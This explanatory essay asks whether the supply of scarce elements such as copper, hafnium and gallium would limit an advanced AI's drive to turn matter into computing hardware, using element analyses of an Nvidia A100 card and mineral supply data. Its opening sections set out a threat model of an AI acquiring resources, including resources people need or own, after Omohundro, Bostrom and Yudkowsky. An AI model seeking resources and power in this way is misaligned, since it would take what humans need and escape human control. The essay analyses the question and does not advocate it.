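# Scarce elements as a limit on turning matter into computing hardware

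## The argument that scarce elements would limit an AI

Many people who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a capable enough system would try to gather vast amounts of matter and energy to pursue almost any goal. Much of that matter would go into computing hardware. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the whole Earth to build supercomputers.

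Today's computers depend on particular elements, some of them rare and some largely controlled by one country, but Minsky's scenario treats the Earth as uniform raw material. An AI with the whole planet available might run out of one metal while nearly all of the planet lay unused. The supply of a few elements, rather than the total mass available, would then limit how far the AI could expand.

### The claim that an AI would seek matter

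The general claim goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to acquire resources and to use them efficiently. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk on the same paper, Omohundro (2009) listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy (energy available to do work) and matter. His running example is a chess-playing robot that nobody has given a hostile goal. More resources would let it play more and better chess, and unless its designers take care, nothing in its goal discourages it from taking them from someone else.

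In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the claim more carefully and called it instrumental convergence. He argued that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. Extra computers could run an AI faster or for longer, and extra matter could go into backups or defences. Even an agent with a modest goal might keep using more resources. If it were built to make 32 paperclips, it could use spare resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, as long as it had nothing better to do with them.

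The most quoted version comes from a chapter by the AI-risk researcher Yudkowsky (2008) in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom repeat its central line, that such an AI neither loves nor hates you, "but you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

All of this concerns motive. The scarcity argument assumes that real systems would have such motives, which is disputed separately. It is an objection to an assumption about means, the *fungibility of matter*, which holds that any kind of matter can serve as raw material for whatever an agent wants to build. Yudkowsky's line about atoms suggests this when read alone, but he wrote it about an AI that already has molecular nanotechnology and can use it to rearrange all the matter in the solar system. Bostrom attached a similar condition. He wrote that with mature technology, matter "could be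 processed to serve almost any goal", but that agents that cannot easily turn generic matter into useful infrastructure may often find that expansion is not worthwhile. People who repeat the conclusion that any matter is useful tend to omit the condition that the agent has such technology.

### Why total mass can mislead

Chemistry rearranges atoms but does not change one element into another, so granite, which is mostly oxygen, silicon and aluminium, cannot replace copper in a design that needs it. Grinding up a mountain of granite yields only the trace of copper already in it. Scientific American's *Phosphorus Famine* compares the Earth to a spaceship, with an essentially fixed total amount of each element on board. Nuclear reactions can change one element into another, but a reactor or an accelerator is a poor substitute for a mine for supplying thousands of tonnes.

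Agricultural chemists had a similar dispute two centuries ago. Van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham's *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants* describes the "humus theory" that prevailed around 1800. It held that plants took in carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from extracts of decayed organic matter, and that a "vital force" inside the plant turned those four elements into any others it needed, including silicon and potassium. The theory thus treated matter as fungible. The German agronomist Carl Sprengel undermined it in 1826, when he analysed the extracts, found nitrates, sulfates, chlorides and phosphates in them, and concluded that these salts were the real nutrients.

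If a plant cannot make its own potassium, a shortage of potassium can stop it growing, however rich the soil is in everything else. In 1828, in a discussion of salt as a fertilizer, Sprengel concluded that a plant that needs twelve substances will not grow if any one is missing, and will grow poorly if it has too little of any one. Justus von Liebig, the more famous chemist, restated the rule in 1855 and added that if a soil is already rich in minerals, more of the same minerals will not raise the yield. The rule is usually called Liebig's law of the minimum, though van der Ploeg and colleagues propose crediting Sprengel as well.

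### The limiting element

The same reasoning applies to anything with a fixed recipe. The *limiting element* is the element that runs out first, given a design's recipe and the stocks available. To find it, divide the stock of each element by that element's share of the finished product, by mass. Each division gives the mass of product that this one element would allow if all the others were free, and the smallest of the results is the most that anyone can build:

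**Maximum product mass = the smallest value, over all elements in the product, of (stock of the element ÷ its mass fraction in the product)**

Suppose a device is 99.9% element A and 0.1% element B by mass, and the builder has 1,000,000 tonnes of A and 200 tonnes of B. There is enough A for about 1,001,000 tonnes of devices, but only enough B for 200,000 tonnes (200 ÷ 0.001). Production therefore stops at 200,000 tonnes, with about 800,000 tonnes of A left over. An estimate based on total mass, which treats the elements as interchangeable, would be about five times as high.

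| Case | Product that A allows (tonnes) | Product that B allows (tonnes) | Maximum (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1,001,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Twice the stock of A | 2,002,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Twice the stock of B | 1,001,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| A new design with 0.01% B | 1,000,100 | 2,000,000 | 1,000,100 |

In the last row, B is still five thousand times rarer than A, but A is now the limiting element. Which element is limiting depends on how rare each one is relative to how much of it the recipe uses.

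The biochemist and novelist Isaac Asimov applied this idea to life as a whole in his 1959 essay "Life's Bottleneck". He divided each element's share of living things by its share of their surroundings and called the ratio a concentration factor. The element with the highest factor is the limiting element. Backyard Nature's *A Bottleneck in Nature* gives his figures for alfalfa. Phosphorus makes up about 0.12% of an average soil and about 0.7% of the plant, so its factor is 5.8, far above that of any other mineral element. The formula above gives the same answer. A tonne of such soil holds 1.2 kilograms of phosphorus, enough for 1.2 ÷ 0.007, or about 170 kilograms of alfalfa, which is the tonne divided by 5.8.

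Asimov also worried about the loss of phosphorus from the land. According to Encyclopedia Asimova's *"Life's Bottleneck," part 2* (2011), he estimated that rivers wash 3.5 million tonnes of it into the sea each year. Since phosphorus is about 1% of living matter, each year's loss would reduce the amount of living matter the land could support by 350 million tonnes. The phosphorus is still on Earth, but land plants cannot reach it, so for the purpose of the formula, it is lost.

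The formula is an idealisation. Factories waste material, so the figure for each element should be the amount that goes into the process, not the amount in the finished product. Recycling raises the limit, because scrapped devices return to the stock. Replacing the stock with yearly supply gives the maximum output per year, which may matter more to an AI than the total. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later restatement of Omohundro's argument, notes that such systems would prefer to get resources sooner, both to use them for longer and to get them before rivals do. An element that is plentiful underground but slow to mine could therefore limit an AI for decades, even if it never ran out.

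### The four premises

With these notions in hand, the scarcity argument runs as follows.

1. Computers need particular elements.
2. The obtainable amount of some of those elements is small against the need.
3. Nothing adequate can replace them.
4. No other limit, such as energy or factories, binds sooner.

Therefore those elements cap the AI's expansion.

The argument needs all four premises. Premise 1 is hard to deny for present-day machines, but as the table shows, it gives the argument little support unless it specifies amounts, because a design that needs only a trace of a rare element may never run short of it.

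Two words in premise 2 are ambiguous. "Obtainable" could mean every atom in the Earth's crust or only what miners can extract at a profit today (a reserve), and these amounts differ enormously. "Need" is a bigger problem. If the agent's need has no upper bound, as with the endless checking of 32 paperclips, then every finite stock is small against it, including silicon and oxygen, and the premise is true but uninteresting. The premise is informative only if it compares how much hardware the scarce elements allow with how much the total mass would allow if matter were fungible. In the invented example these differed by a factor of five, which might hardly matter to an ambitious AI, but a factor of a million would.

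The analogy with plants seems weakest at premise 3. Phosphorus forms part of cell membranes and of the backbone of DNA, and an alfalfa plant cannot redesign its DNA the way an engineer can redesign a chip. Even in biology, the strict law of the minimum has critics, because a good supply of one factor can sometimes partly make up for a shortage of another, and organisms adapt to ease whatever constrains them most. If a designer can choose the recipe, the real maximum is the largest value the formula gives for any workable recipe. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is also debatable what counts as an "adequate" substitute, since one that makes each computer half as good is still worthwhile if it allows ten times as many computers.

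Under premise 4, the scarce element is the *binding limit*, the constraint that stops growth first. Relaxing any other constraint would then change nothing. Suppose element B allows 200,000 tonnes of devices but the available power stations can run only 50,000 tonnes. B is still scarce in the ordinary sense, but its scarcity has no effect because power stops growth first. Someone could therefore accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion.

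Even if the conclusion holds, it limits the mass of hardware an AI could build, not the amount of computation that hardware could do. Omohundro's drives include efficiency as well as acquisition, and an AI that got ten times as much computation from each gram of a scarce metal would have ten times the compute under the same limit.

A cap would not make an AI less greedy for resources either. In the invented example, one more tonne of A would not let the builder make any more devices, while one more tonne of B would let it make another thousand tonnes of them. The builder would therefore lose interest in most of the planet but strongly want more B, including any that people already own. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, made the broader point that humans need scarce resources to survive and AIs may have other uses for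 them.

### Before and after mature nanotechnology

*Molecular manufacturing*, also called atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed way of making things with machines that place molecules in chosen positions. *Mature nanotechnology* is molecular manufacturing advanced enough to make large products, including its own factories, quickly and cheaply.

The proposal comes chiefly from the engineer Eric Drexler. Nobody has built such a system, and Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, say it may not be feasible. A review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus on whether it is possible even in principle. A US National Academy of Sciences report identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that no one could reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency that such manufacturing would eventually reach. Britain's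 Royal Society saw no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible.

Even if molecular manufacturing works, it rearranges atoms without changing them into other elements, so the formula for the limiting element still applies to its products. Drexler himself told Open Philanthropy that the idea does not include a universal assembler able to make any possible object, and the physicist Philip Moriarty suggested that it would work only with a limited range of materials.

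Proponents of this approach intend to build from abundant elements, above all carbon. That changes which elements the hardware needs, and so changes premises 1 and 3. It also bears on the line about atoms, because a human body is mostly oxygen, carbon and hydrogen. Those elements are of little use to a chip factory that has run short of gallium, but a factory that builds with carbon could use the body as raw material.

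Premise 4 also changes, but in the opposite direction. With present methods, an AI would have to wait for mines, power stations and chip plants, any of which might hold it back before an element ran out. Drexler's published targets include production systems that double their own capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. A one-kilogram factory that doubled at that rate and never ran short of inputs would outweigh the Earth in under ten days. Something would stop it long before then, perhaps waste heat or a lack of energy. But with factories no longer the bottleneck, a shortage of some element becomes a more plausible limit, provided the new recipes still contain a scarce element.

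## Which elements computers contain, and how much of each

Premise 1 of the scarcity argument, that computers need particular elements, is easy to support with a list. The most advanced chips take over 300 materials to make, according to *Mineral Demands for Resilient Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. But the argument also depends on amounts, so we need to know what each element does in a computer and how many grams of it that takes.

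### Inside the chip

A chip is a piece of very pure silicon with up to billions of transistors on its surface. Pure silicon conducts electricity poorly, so engineers add traces of other elements, called *dopants*. Phosphorus and arsenic atoms contribute spare electrons, while boron atoms leave gaps that also carry current. A transistor is a switch built from regions with different dopants, and the voltage on an electrode called the gate turns it on or off. Every chip needs dopants to work, but most of the silicon contains less than one dopant atom per million silicon atoms, so they add almost nothing to the chip's weight.

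A thin insulating layer separates a transistor's gate from the silicon below. Chipmakers used to make this layer from silicon dioxide, but as transistors shrank it became only a few atoms thick, and current leaked through. Hafnium oxide responds more strongly to an electric field, so the gate can control the transistor just as well through a thicker layer, which leaks less. Memory chips also use hafnium oxide in their capacitors, and Argus Media's *Semiconductors alter minor metal demand/supply balances* (2025) mentions possible new kinds of memory that would use it to hold data without power.

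Germanium atoms are larger than silicon atoms, so a pocket of silicon-germanium beside a transistor strains the neighbouring silicon crystal, and charge moves faster through strained silicon. CSIS describes the amounts of germanium used as minute. Early transistors, by contrast, were made of germanium. High-purity silicon began to replace it in the early 1970s, according to the US Geological Survey's *Germanium Statistics and Information*.

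Many layers of wiring sit above the transistors. The wires are mostly copper, which has a lower electrical resistance than any other metal except silver. Copper atoms tend to drift into silicon and spoil the transistors, so a thin barrier, often of tantalum and tantalum nitride, lines each wire. Chipmakers have traditionally used tungsten for the contacts that touch the transistors, because it stays in place and tolerates heat.

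Copper's resistance rises steeply in wires only tens of nanometres wide, because electrons keep hitting the walls. Narrowing the wire raises resistance less in cobalt, molybdenum and ruthenium, where electrons already travel a shorter distance between collisions. These metals can also work with a thinner barrier, or none. Chipmakers therefore use or test them for the smallest wires and contacts, though copper conducts better everywhere else.

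### Around the chip

A processor that draws 400 watts at about one volt needs some 400 amperes. Electricity reaches the data centre at a far higher voltage, and each conversion to a lower one loses some of it as heat. Gallium nitride transistors withstand high voltages and switch quickly, so converters can be smaller and more efficient. Argus Media reports that their use is growing in AI equipment and cars. Gallium arsenide, a related compound, is used in high-frequency circuits and in devices that emit or detect light. Schnebele's *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey summary, reports that integrated circuits made from the two compounds account for 73% of US gallium consumption, and lists high-performance computers among their uses.

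Capacitors close to the processor store charge and release it when millions of transistors switch at once, which keeps the voltage from dipping. Tantalum is good for compact capacitors because a very thin film of its oxide, grown over porous metal powder, holds a lot of charge in a small space.

Data centres send much of their data between machines as light through glass fibre. Silicon emits light very poorly, but indium phosphide emits it efficiently at the wavelengths that the fibre transmits best, so it is the usual material for the lasers and many of the detectors. Some data-centre components also contain indium solders, according to *Indium* (Crangle). Most indium goes into transparent coatings for flat screens, and Argus Media puts the semiconductor share at about 10%. The fibre contains germanium dioxide, which raises the refractive index of the core and so keeps the light from escaping.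 Fibre optics was the largest American use of germanium in 2025, according to *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026).

Nearly all the power a processor draws ends up as heat. Manufacturers use copper for heatsinks and for the cold plates of liquid cooling systems because it conducts heat better than any cheaper metal. They also use aluminium, which is lighter and cheaper. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) points out that AI servers also need more copper than ordinary ones for distributing power, because their racks carry larger currents. The report also mentions magnets containing rare-earth elements in hard disks and in cooling fans and pumps.

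### Materials used up in manufacture

Making a chip requires some elements that do not end up in it. Neon is a buffer gas in the lasers that print circuit patterns. Hydrogen fluoride, which manufacturers make from the mineral fluorspar, etches silicon and removes impurities. Helium carries heat away from silicon wafers during processing and helps engineers find leaks in vacuum equipment. Yttrium oxide coats the inside walls of etching chambers to protect them from corrosion by the plasma, and the coating slowly wears away.

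Chipmaking wastes a lot even of the elements that remain in the chip, because many steps deposit a layer and then etch most of it off. Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) allowed for this in *More than Carbon*, a life-cycle study of an Nvidia processor, by assuming a loss for each element, with smaller losses for the more expensive ones.

The amount of a consumable needed to make each device depends on factory practice as well as the chip's design. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 cut the supply of neon, chipmakers adapted their processes to use less.

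### The elements in one AI processor

The Nvidia A100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip that AI developers use for training because it performs many calculations in parallel. Nvidia released it in 2020, and it was the most widely used processor for training AI until late 2023. It comes as a card of about 1.5 kilograms that plugs into a server. *From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the card's mass by element.

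They separated the card into its casing, heatsink, circuit board, power packages (the parts that step down the voltage) and main chip with its memory. They left the casing out of the chemical analysis because the preparation would have burned most of it away. They ground up each of the other four groups, heated it to 500°C for two hours to destroy the plastics, ground the residue to a fine powder and took 1.2-gram samples.

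No single acid dissolves everything in a circuit board, so the team used three mixtures, at 240°C and 60 times atmospheric pressure. One contained tetrafluoroboric acid, for elements that are hard to analyse, such as silicon, tantalum and gallium. Finally, the team used optical emission spectroscopy, in which an instrument sprays the solution into a plasma hot enough to make atoms glow. Each element glows at its own wavelengths, and the brightness at those wavelengths gives the amount.

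Falk and colleagues found 32 elements. These are the main ones, with a few valuable ones added:

| Element | Heatsink (g) | Circuit board (g) | Power packages (g) | Chip and memory (g) | Total (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,300 | 68.7 | 6.0 | 0.08 | 1,374 |
| Iron | 1.6 | 41.7 | 2.2 | 0.002 | 45.5 |
| Tin | 9.2 | 8.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 20.3 |
| Silicon | 0 | 9.4 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 13.4 |
| Nickel | 8.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 11.1 |
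| Aluminium | 1.9 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.9 |
| Chromium | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.001 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Silver | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.55 |
| Palladium | 0.049 | 0.149 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| Gold | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.043 |
| Cobalt | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.017 |

There were also several grams each of calcium, barium and bismuth, and between 0.3 and 1.5 grams each of titanium, zinc, manganese, boron, sodium, lead and magnesium. The remaining eleven elements came to less than 0.1 grams each: selenium, antimony, lithium, platinum, arsenic, potassium, beryllium, thallium, vanadium, strontium and cadmium.

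By weight, an A100 is mostly a copper heatsink. The chip and memory, which do all the computing, account for about 13 grams of the measured elements, or less than 1%. The circuit board contains more than twice as much silicon as the chip and memory do, presumably in glass fibre, which would also explain much of the boron.

Falk and colleagues give a total for beryllium in their text that is a thousand times smaller than the one in their table, and they count mercury among the metals present although the table has no entry for it. Their figures of 5.3 grams of chromium and only 0.08 grams of copper in the chip also look odd, since the wiring in chips and their packaging is mostly copper. These problems don't affect the dominance of the heatsink, but the figures for the chip are probably not reliable to the three significant digits given.

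For comparison, Schön and colleagues reproduce estimates for a standard 15.8-kilogram server without AI processors, which contains less copper than a single A100 card. The server has over 12 kilograms of iron and its alloys, 1,420 grams of aluminium, 1,000 grams of copper, 60 grams of tin, 10 grams of tungsten, 1.2 grams of gold and 0.3 grams of tantalum. It also has 0.7 to 5 grams of rare earths, depending on its hard disks.

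Schön and colleagues attribute the tungsten to chip wiring, which is hard to believe. Ten grams would cover more than 70 whole wafers (the silicon discs, 300 millimetres across, on which manufacturers make chips) with a solid layer of tungsten 100 nanometres thick. Either the tungsten is in some other part of the server or the estimate is too high.

Grams of metal per calculation would matter more to an AI that wanted computation than grams per card. Falk and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took the equivalent of the full working lives of 1,174 to 8,800 A100 cards. The high figure assumes that cards last one year and that training achieves 20% of their peak speed, while the low figure assumes three years and 50%. The gap comes entirely from how the owner runs the cards, and it changes the metal used per calculation by a factor of more than seven. At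 the high end, the cards would contain about 12 tonnes of copper, 180 kilograms of tin and 375 grams of gold. The amount of computation is also a guess, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design.

### Why some elements do not appear

The A100 results do not include gallium, germanium, hafnium, indium, molybdenum, ruthenium, tantalum, tungsten or any rare earth. They also lack phosphorus, a standard dopant. At least some of these elements are almost certainly in the card, since a chip of this type normally has hafnium in its gate insulators and tungsten in its contacts.

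In several cases the likely explanation is that the element is used elsewhere in the data centre. Indium phosphide lasers are in the optical modules at the ends of network cables, germanium dioxide is in the cables, and gallium nitride is mostly useful in power supplies, all of which are separate from the card.

The card's capacitors could have contained tantalum, but the other results suggest that Nvidia used a different kind. The circuit board contains 2.87 grams of barium for every gram of titanium, which is the ratio in barium titanate, the ceramic in most small capacitors. Falk and colleagues prepared samples with tantalum and gallium in mind but do not mention hafnium, so their results are better evidence that the card lacks tantalum and gallium than that it lacks hafnium.

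An element can also be present in amounts too small to detect. Thermo Fisher Scientific, which sells such instruments, puts the lower limit of optical emission spectroscopy at parts per billion, and that of a related method that sorts atoms by mass at parts per trillion. These limits apply to the dissolved sample, in which acid has diluted the solid many times over. The smallest entries for the heatsink and the chip correspond to roughly one or two parts per million of the solid. If the team looked for an element and it isn't in the table, the whole card therefore probably contains less than a few milligrams of it, and the chip less than a few tens of micrograms.

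Sampling weakens even that conclusion somewhat. The team tested 1.2 grams from a heatsink of well over a kilogram, so the test could miss an element concentrated in one small part if the powder was unevenly mixed. The analysis also left between 1.7% and 7.6% of each component's mass unmeasured, a total of about 30 grams per card, which is more than all the tin. Much of this is probably oxygen, which the method does not measure, but the rest could easily include a few milligrams of a rarer element.

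The larger gap is everything outside the card. Falk and colleagues excluded networking, storage, racks, cooling systems, power supplies and the building, as well as the metal lost in refining and manufacture, and call their results a conservative lower bound. Including these would increase the totals for steel, copper and aluminium, and would add indium, germanium and gallium from optical modules, fibres and power converters. The A100 results therefore support only the claim that an AI processor card contains at most traces of the minor metals. A whole data centre contains more, and nobody appears to have published a comparable chemical analysis of one.

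### How far a tonne of hafnium goes

Chemical analysis did not detect the hafnium, but the amount can be calculated from the thickness of the film. Suppose a chipmaker covers an entire 300-millimetre wafer with a flat film of hafnium oxide 2 nanometres thick.

- **Area of the wafer:** π × (15 cm)² ≈ 707 cm²
- **Volume of the film:** 707 cm² × 0.0000002 cm ≈ 0.00014 cm³
- **Mass of the oxide,** at 9.7 grams per cm³: about 1.4 milligrams
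- **Mass of the hafnium,** which is 85% of the oxide: about 1.2 milligrams

At that rate, one tonne of hafnium would cover roughly 860 million wafers. Andrew Matheson, the head of a metal producer, put world production at about 138 tonnes in 2024, in a conference talk reported by Argus Media. That would be enough for around 120 billion wafers a year.

The production figure comes from one person in the industry, Matheson, and official statistics cannot confirm it. *Zirconium and Hafnium* (Johnston, 2026) states that no data on world hafnium production and no quantitative estimates of reserves are available. But the result would hardly change if the production figure were wrong by a factor of two.

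A much bigger problem is that the calculation falls far short of what chipmakers buy. Matheson put their hafnium use at 40 tonnes in 2024. Assuming a round figure of 100 million wafers of this size a year, that is about 0.4 grams per wafer, over 300 times the 1.2 milligrams in one flat film.

Several things could account for the difference. The surfaces are not flat. In modern transistors the film wraps around raised fins of silicon, and in memory chips it lines deep, narrow holes whose walls have many times the area of the wafer. Some chips have several such films. Deposition also wastes hafnium, because the vapour coats the chamber walls and pumps remove whatever does not react. Some of the 40 tonnes goes into filaments and electrodes instead of oxide films.

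Hafnium could not plausibly limit chip production if each wafer needs only 1.2 milligrams. If each needs 0.4 grams, the world's entire output of 138 tonnes would support only about three and a half times as many wafers as today, leaving none for jet engine alloys or nuclear reactor control rods. Matheson expected chip use to reach 64 tonnes by 2030 and was unsure whether supply could grow enough to meet total demand.

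An AI short of hafnium would presumably not keep pumping most of it out of the chamber, though. The flat-film figure is closer to what the physics requires, while 0.4 grams is what chipmakers use when the metal is a trivial part of their costs. At the 2025 price of $3,800 per kilogram that Johnston gives, 0.4 grams costs about $1.50. The long-run need for hafnium probably lies between the two figures, depending on how much of the difference comes from avoidable losses and how much from folded surfaces, which are part of the design.

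Falk and colleagues measured about 1,353 square millimetres of silicon in the A100's chip package, nearly 2% of a wafer. A single flat film over that area holds 22 micrograms of hafnium, while the card contains 1,374 grams of copper, about 60 million times as much. By the formula for the limiting element, a builder of A100s would run out of copper before hafnium unless the stock of copper was more than about 60 million times the stock of hafnium. But chipmakers now consume 0.4 grams of hafnium per wafer. At that rate, the card needs only about 180,000 times as much copper as hafnium, and it is no longer obvious which metal would run out first.

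### Indispensable, or needed in quantity

An element is *indispensable* to a design if the design does not work without it. It is *needed in quantity* if the design takes a large amount of it compared with the supply. People often assume, without noticing, that an indispensable element is also needed in quantity. Hafnium in the gate insulator is indispensable to today's transistors but makes up a tiny part of the product. Copper in a heatsink is not indispensable, because a designer could replace it with aluminium and accept worse cooling, but a large fleet of A100s would need a great deal of it.

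If supply is suddenly interrupted, a chip plant that runs out of an indispensable element such as hafnium has to stop, however little it normally uses. But small amounts are easy to stockpile in advance, although gases such as neon and helium are harder to store than metals. One tonne of hafnium would make a cube about 42 centimetres on a side. Even at 0.4 grams per wafer, it would last a plant that processes 100,000 wafers a month for about two years.

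An element can permanently cap an AI's expansion only if it is indispensable and needed in quantity. A supporter of the scarcity argument could reply that a single shortage is enough to stop production, and that a list of over 300 materials gives many chances for one. This is partly right, but many of those materials are different compounds of the same few dozen elements. *More than Carbon* models A100 manufacture using 46 elements. The supply of each would still have to cover the amount needed, and the supply of a rare trace element might not, even though the product contains only milligrams of it.

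Judging by the A100 alone, the elements a card contains most of by weight are copper, iron, tin, silicon and nickel. Iron and silicon are among the most common elements in the Earth's crust, so weight alone would suggest copper, tin and nickel as the possible limits on making more hardware. Governments worry more about gallium and germanium, but Falk and colleagues found neither in the card.

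## What makes an element scarce

Building A100s takes far more copper than gallium, yet gallium is the metal people usually call scarce. The word "scarce" has several meanings. An element may have a low *crustal abundance*, making up only a small share of the Earth's crust by mass. It may be fairly common in the crust but so evenly spread that few deposits are worth mining. Industry may produce little of it, perhaps because demand is low. Or a single country may control most of the supply.

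Premise 2 of the scarcity argument is that the obtainable amount of some elements is small compared with the need. Its meaning depends on why an element is scarce. Low abundance would limit an AI permanently, whereas one country's control of a metal lasts only until someone else builds a refinery.

### Nine elements compared

The abundances of silicon, aluminium and carbon in the table below come from the geologist Brian Skinner's *Earth resources* (1979), which also puts gallium at twice the abundance of lead. The other abundances are rounded textbook values, and published estimates for such rare elements often differ by a factor of two or more. Most of the 2025 figures come from the US Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026). The outputs of silicon, aluminium and carbon are only round numbers for comparison.

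| Element | Crustal abundance (parts per million) | Output in 2025 (tonnes) | Known reserves or resources (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 272,000 | roughly 10 million | no practical limit (quartz and sand) |
| Aluminium | 80,000 | over 70 million | billions, in bauxite |
| Carbon | 200 | about 10 billion, mostly as fuel | hundreds of billions in coal alone |
| Copper | 60 | 23 million | reserves 980 million, resources about 5 billion |
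| Gallium | 20 | 900 | resources over 1 million, in bauxite |
| Hafnium | 3 | no official figure | no estimate |
| Tantalum | 2 | 2,500 | reserves of 400,000 in the four countries with figures |
| Germanium | 1.5 | no reliable figure | no estimate |
| Indium | 0.05 to 0.25 | 1,100 | no estimate |

An element's abundance is a poor guide to how much of it industry extracts. Carbon is only ten times as abundant as gallium, but industry extracts about ten million times as much of it. Living things and chemical processes have concentrated carbon in coal, oil and limestone, but no process has concentrated gallium in the same way.

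A mineral can also be scarce when its element is not. Diamond is only an arrangement of carbon atoms, so factories can make it. In 2025 they made more than 15 billion carats of synthetic diamond, or about 3,000 tonnes. That is nearly nine times the world's reserves of natural industrial diamond, which USGS puts at about 1.7 billion carats.

An element's output may be low because demand is low, even if the element isn't scarce. The world outside the United States produced 6,100 tonnes of lithium in 1994. By 2025, after lithium-ion batteries had become common, world production was 290,000 tonnes, almost fifty times as much.

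When a few suppliers control an element, the reason is often where it is refined more than where it is mined. China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, which comes from ore instead of scrap, but bauxite, an ore that contains gallium, is mined in many countries. According to Schnebele, Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany all stopped producing primary gallium between 2013 and 2016, and companies have announced new projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea. The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, describes a similar pattern in rare earths. By 2035, announced mines outside the leading producer could supply nearly 50,000 tonnes a year, but the planned refineries could process less than 40,000.

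Governments call a mineral *critical* if they judge it important to the economy and its supply at risk of interruption. For the 2025 American list, officials modelled 1,200 supply disruptions across 84 minerals. They listed a mineral if the loss to the US economy, weighted by probability, exceeded $2 million a year. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the results largely reflect dependence on imports and the concentration of production in a few places. The list now includes silicon, the second most abundant element in the crust, and metallurgical coal, which is mostly carbon. The list is therefore a poor guide to whether an AI would run out of a given mineral.

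### Reserves and resources

Geologists classify metal in the ground by how well they know the deposit and whether mining it would be profitable. A *resource* is a known or inferred concentration of a mineral that miners can extract now or may be able to in future, and a *reserve* is the part of it that is profitable to mine today.

Copper has the best figures. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) lists reserves of 980 million tonnes, about 43 years of mining at the 2025 rate. Identified resources contain 1.5 billion tonnes of unmined copper, and geologists expect undiscovered deposits to hold another 3.5 billion. The identified and undiscovered copper together would last about 217 years at the same rate.

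Both kinds of estimate change as people explore and technology improves. The economist John Tilton (2019) points out in *Our mental models of mineral depletion* that the USGS estimate of copper resources rose from 2.3 billion tonnes in 2000 to 5.6 billion less than two decades later. The larger figure seems to include about 600 million tonnes that miners had already extracted, but even without them the estimate more than doubled. Mining companies treat reserves as a working inventory and have little reason to pay for proving more ore than they will need for the next few decades. Reserves can therefore stay at 40 years' worth of supply for a long time.

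Reserve figures also depend on the reporting standard, and some countries have no published figure. Friedline (2026), in *Tantalum*, gives Australia 120,000 tonnes of tantalum reserves, of which only 33,000 meet the reporting code that Australian mining companies use. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mined about half the world's tantalum in 2025 but has no reserve figure, so the total of published reserves leaves out the largest producer. A blank in the table above means that nobody has published an estimate, not that little is left.

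### Gallium in bauxite

Gallium is twice as abundant as lead, but there are no gallium mines as there are for lead. Skinner explains this by the size of the atoms. In a mineral's crystal structure, an atom of one element can often replace an atom of another if it has a similar charge and its radius differs by less than about 15%. Gallium ions are only about 9% larger than aluminium ions, so gallium replaces aluminium in minerals almost without limit and hardly ever forms minerals of its own. Lead fits less easily into common minerals, so it separates out as lead ore when hot water or some other process concentrates it.

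Producers get most of their gallium from bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Refineries dissolve bauxite in hot caustic soda to extract alumina (aluminium oxide), and much of the gallium dissolves too. The refineries reuse the liquid, so gallium builds up in it until a separate process can extract it. Bauxite contains about 50 parts per million of gallium on average, only two or three times as much as ordinary crust, whereas copper ore with a typical 0.7% copper is over a hundred times richer in copper than the crust.

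Schnebele estimates that the world's bauxite resources contain over a million tonnes of gallium. At a concentration of 50 parts per million, that gallium would be spread through at least 20 billion tonnes of bauxite. At the 2025 output of 900 tonnes a year, a million tonnes of gallium would last about 1,100 years, or about 110 years if refiners could recover only a tenth of it.

The 1,100-year figure is misleading, though, because aluminium producers are using up the bauxite that contains this gallium, whether or not anyone extracts it. They use roughly 400 million tonnes of bauxite a year, containing about 20,000 tonnes of gallium. They recover less than 5% of that gallium, and most of the rest ends up in the alumina or in the red mud that refineries discard. At the current rate of use, they would process 20 billion tonnes of bauxite in 50 years. The unrecovered gallium would still exist,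 but mostly in waste and in aluminium products, where it would probably be harder to recover.

AI data centres use gallium mainly for power conversion, as described in the previous section. A film of gallium nitride 5 micrometres thick across a 200-millimetre wafer contains about 0.8 grams of gallium, and each wafer yields hundreds of power transistors or more. Without losses, 900 tonnes of gallium would be enough for about 1.1 billion wafers. Even if manufacturers wasted nine-tenths of it, they could still make over 100 million wafers a year. Gallium arsenide devices use much more gallium because the whole wafer is made of the compound, but AI processors don't compute with them.

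### Why by-product metals respond weakly to price

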